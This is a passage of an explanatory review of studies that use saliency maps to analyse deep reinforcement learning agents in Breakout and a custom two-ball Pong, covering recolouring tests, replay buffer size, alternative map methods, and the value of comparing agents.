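DQN and QR-DQN keep past transitions in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, whereas A2C and PPO learn from recent play. To test whether this difference mattered, the researchers trained new agents with buffers of 100 to 1,000,000 transitions. With larger buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms, which differ in many ways, because only the buffer size changed. But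 each setting had only three agents, and the effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so the buffer is probably not the whole explanation.

Blüml and colleagues also recoloured objects in Breakout, using agents from other sources, and their results agree only in part:

| Agent | Ordinary Breakout | All bricks red | Paddle and ball red |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 123 | 144 | 4 |
| C51 | 41 | 23 | 2 |
| i-DQN | 259 | 103 | 8 |
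| MDQN | 284 | 261 | 15 |
| PPO | 391 | 413 | 4 |
| IMPALA | 303 | 247 | 76 |

PPO coped with the new bricks in both studies, but DQN did so only in this one. Of the DQN variants C51, i-DQN and MDQN, only i-DQN clearly got worse, since the uncertainty ranges for the other two overlap. The claim that DQN-type agents in general depend on the bricks' colour is therefore too strong.

The colour used may explain part of the disagreement. Atari agents usually receive the screen in greyscale, so a new colour matters only if it changes the brightness, and red is already one of the colours in the wall. Beylier and colleagues don't name the colour they used. A useful next step would be to calculate profiles for the DQN agents that coped with red bricks. If profiles predict robustness, the bricks should have a small share in these agents' profiles.

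### Two balls with different rewards

Atari games allow only limited control over rewards, so Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong in three versions and trained A2C agents on each:

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing it | None |
| Distractor | Same | No reward |
| Dual | Same | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

In the baseline and distractor versions, the first ball had the most saliency for trained agents. In the dual version, the second ball had more saliency than the first. The agent earns a point every time it hits the second ball, but earns a point from the first only when that ball gets past the opponent. The saliency profiles of 50 distractor agents and 50 dual agents were almost completely separate (R = 0.97, where 1 means complete separation).

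To compare the saliency profiles with behaviour, the researchers gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach one ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. Distractor agents sometimes went for the second ball even though it earned no reward, and their profiles reflected this by giving that ball some saliency.

This is good evidence that the profiles are related to behaviour, but it comes from comparing groups. A stronger test would be whether, within one version, the agents with the most saliency on the second ball also chose it most often.

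According to the paper, only the rewards differ between the distractor and dual versions, but its appendix lists another difference. The second ball bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor version and passes through it in the dual version. Some of the difference in saliency could therefore come from how the ball moves.

The other problem, as in ordinary Pong, is the opponent. The program keeps the opponent level with the first ball, so an agent could find that ball by following the opponent. It may even need the opponent to tell the balls apart, because they look similar in the grey images the agents see. One ball is white and the other yellow, which the usual conversion turns into brightness values of about 236 and 226 out of 255. The researchers trained further agents with the colours swapped and found the same preferences in the profiles, so colour doesn't explain why one ball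 gets more saliency. Hiding or freezing the opponent during the choice trials would test whether the agents can recognise the rewarded ball without it.

### Other map methods and a shared layer

The main results also appeared with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur perturbation. With all three, the maps for DQN and QR-DQN favoured the bricks in Breakout, and the maps for the custom Pong favoured the same ball as before, though less distinctly. The exact shares of saliency varied. For A2C and PPO, SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share than the other methods did, possibly because it spread saliency from the ball or score display onto the bricks.

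The earlier finding that the simulated arm used vision more when its buttons moved held up less well than the other results. Plain gradients showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive.

The replication is also limited because the three extra methods measure what affects the last hidden layer, but not how the output layer uses it. The blur maps that failed the sanity check have much the same limitation. The agreement between methods makes it less likely that the results are an artifact of relevance propagation, but it doesn't show that the maps explain the agents' choices.

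Even the main method can't separate the policy from the value estimate. In A2C and PPO, both outputs use the same last hidden layer, and the profile describes what feeds into that layer. A brick share of 20% could come mostly from the actor or mostly from the critic, whose value estimate depends on how many points are left to win. In DQN, a share of 60% could partly reflect the state value contained in every Q-value.

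Recolouring the bricks made DQN's play collapse, which shows that the bricks affected its choice of action. If the new colour had shifted all the Q-values equally, the agent would have chosen the same moves. The test is less informative for A2C and PPO, because these agents don't use the critic when they play. Their critics could depend heavily on the bricks' colour without affecting the score. Separate maps of the policy and value outputs would show whether each depends on the colour.

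The profile is also limited to objects that someone labelled in advance, so it can't reveal any other cue. It has no entry for the ball's speed or for relations such as the distance between ball and paddle. For the agent that followed its opponent, the profile would give each paddle a share but wouldn't show that the agent was matching its paddle's height to its opponent's.

### Comparing agents instead of reading one frame

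An object's size affects its share of the saliency. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in their Pong, its share grew considerably even in an untrained network. An object that is bright in a single frame's saliency map may therefore be important to the agent or just large.

Comparing two agents on the same screens removes much of this uncertainty. Suppose the method overstates the bricks' share by 10 percentage points because they cover so much of the screen. If the error is about the same for both agents, shares of 60% and 20% are each about 10 points too high, but the 40-point gap is still roughly correct. The second agent's map shows roughly how bright the bricks look when a network depends on them less, which can't be determined from one map. The control agents in the hint-pixel experiment served the same purpose.

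The comparison also gives a testable prediction that recolouring the bricks should hurt one pair of algorithms more than the other. Interpretations of a single frame usually don't give predictions this specific. The score-display control then makes it unlikely that the first pair is just more sensitive to any change on the screen.

Researchers could apply the same approach to the Pong agents that follow their opponent. *HackAtari* already includes PPO agents trained on ordinary Pong and others trained with the opponent that freezes. If the agents trained on ordinary Pong gave the opponent's paddle a much larger share on the same 50 inputs, that would be a reason for suspicion before anyone hid the paddle, but not proof, because they might just aim more carefully. Researchers would still have to move or freeze the opponent and see where the agent's paddle goes.
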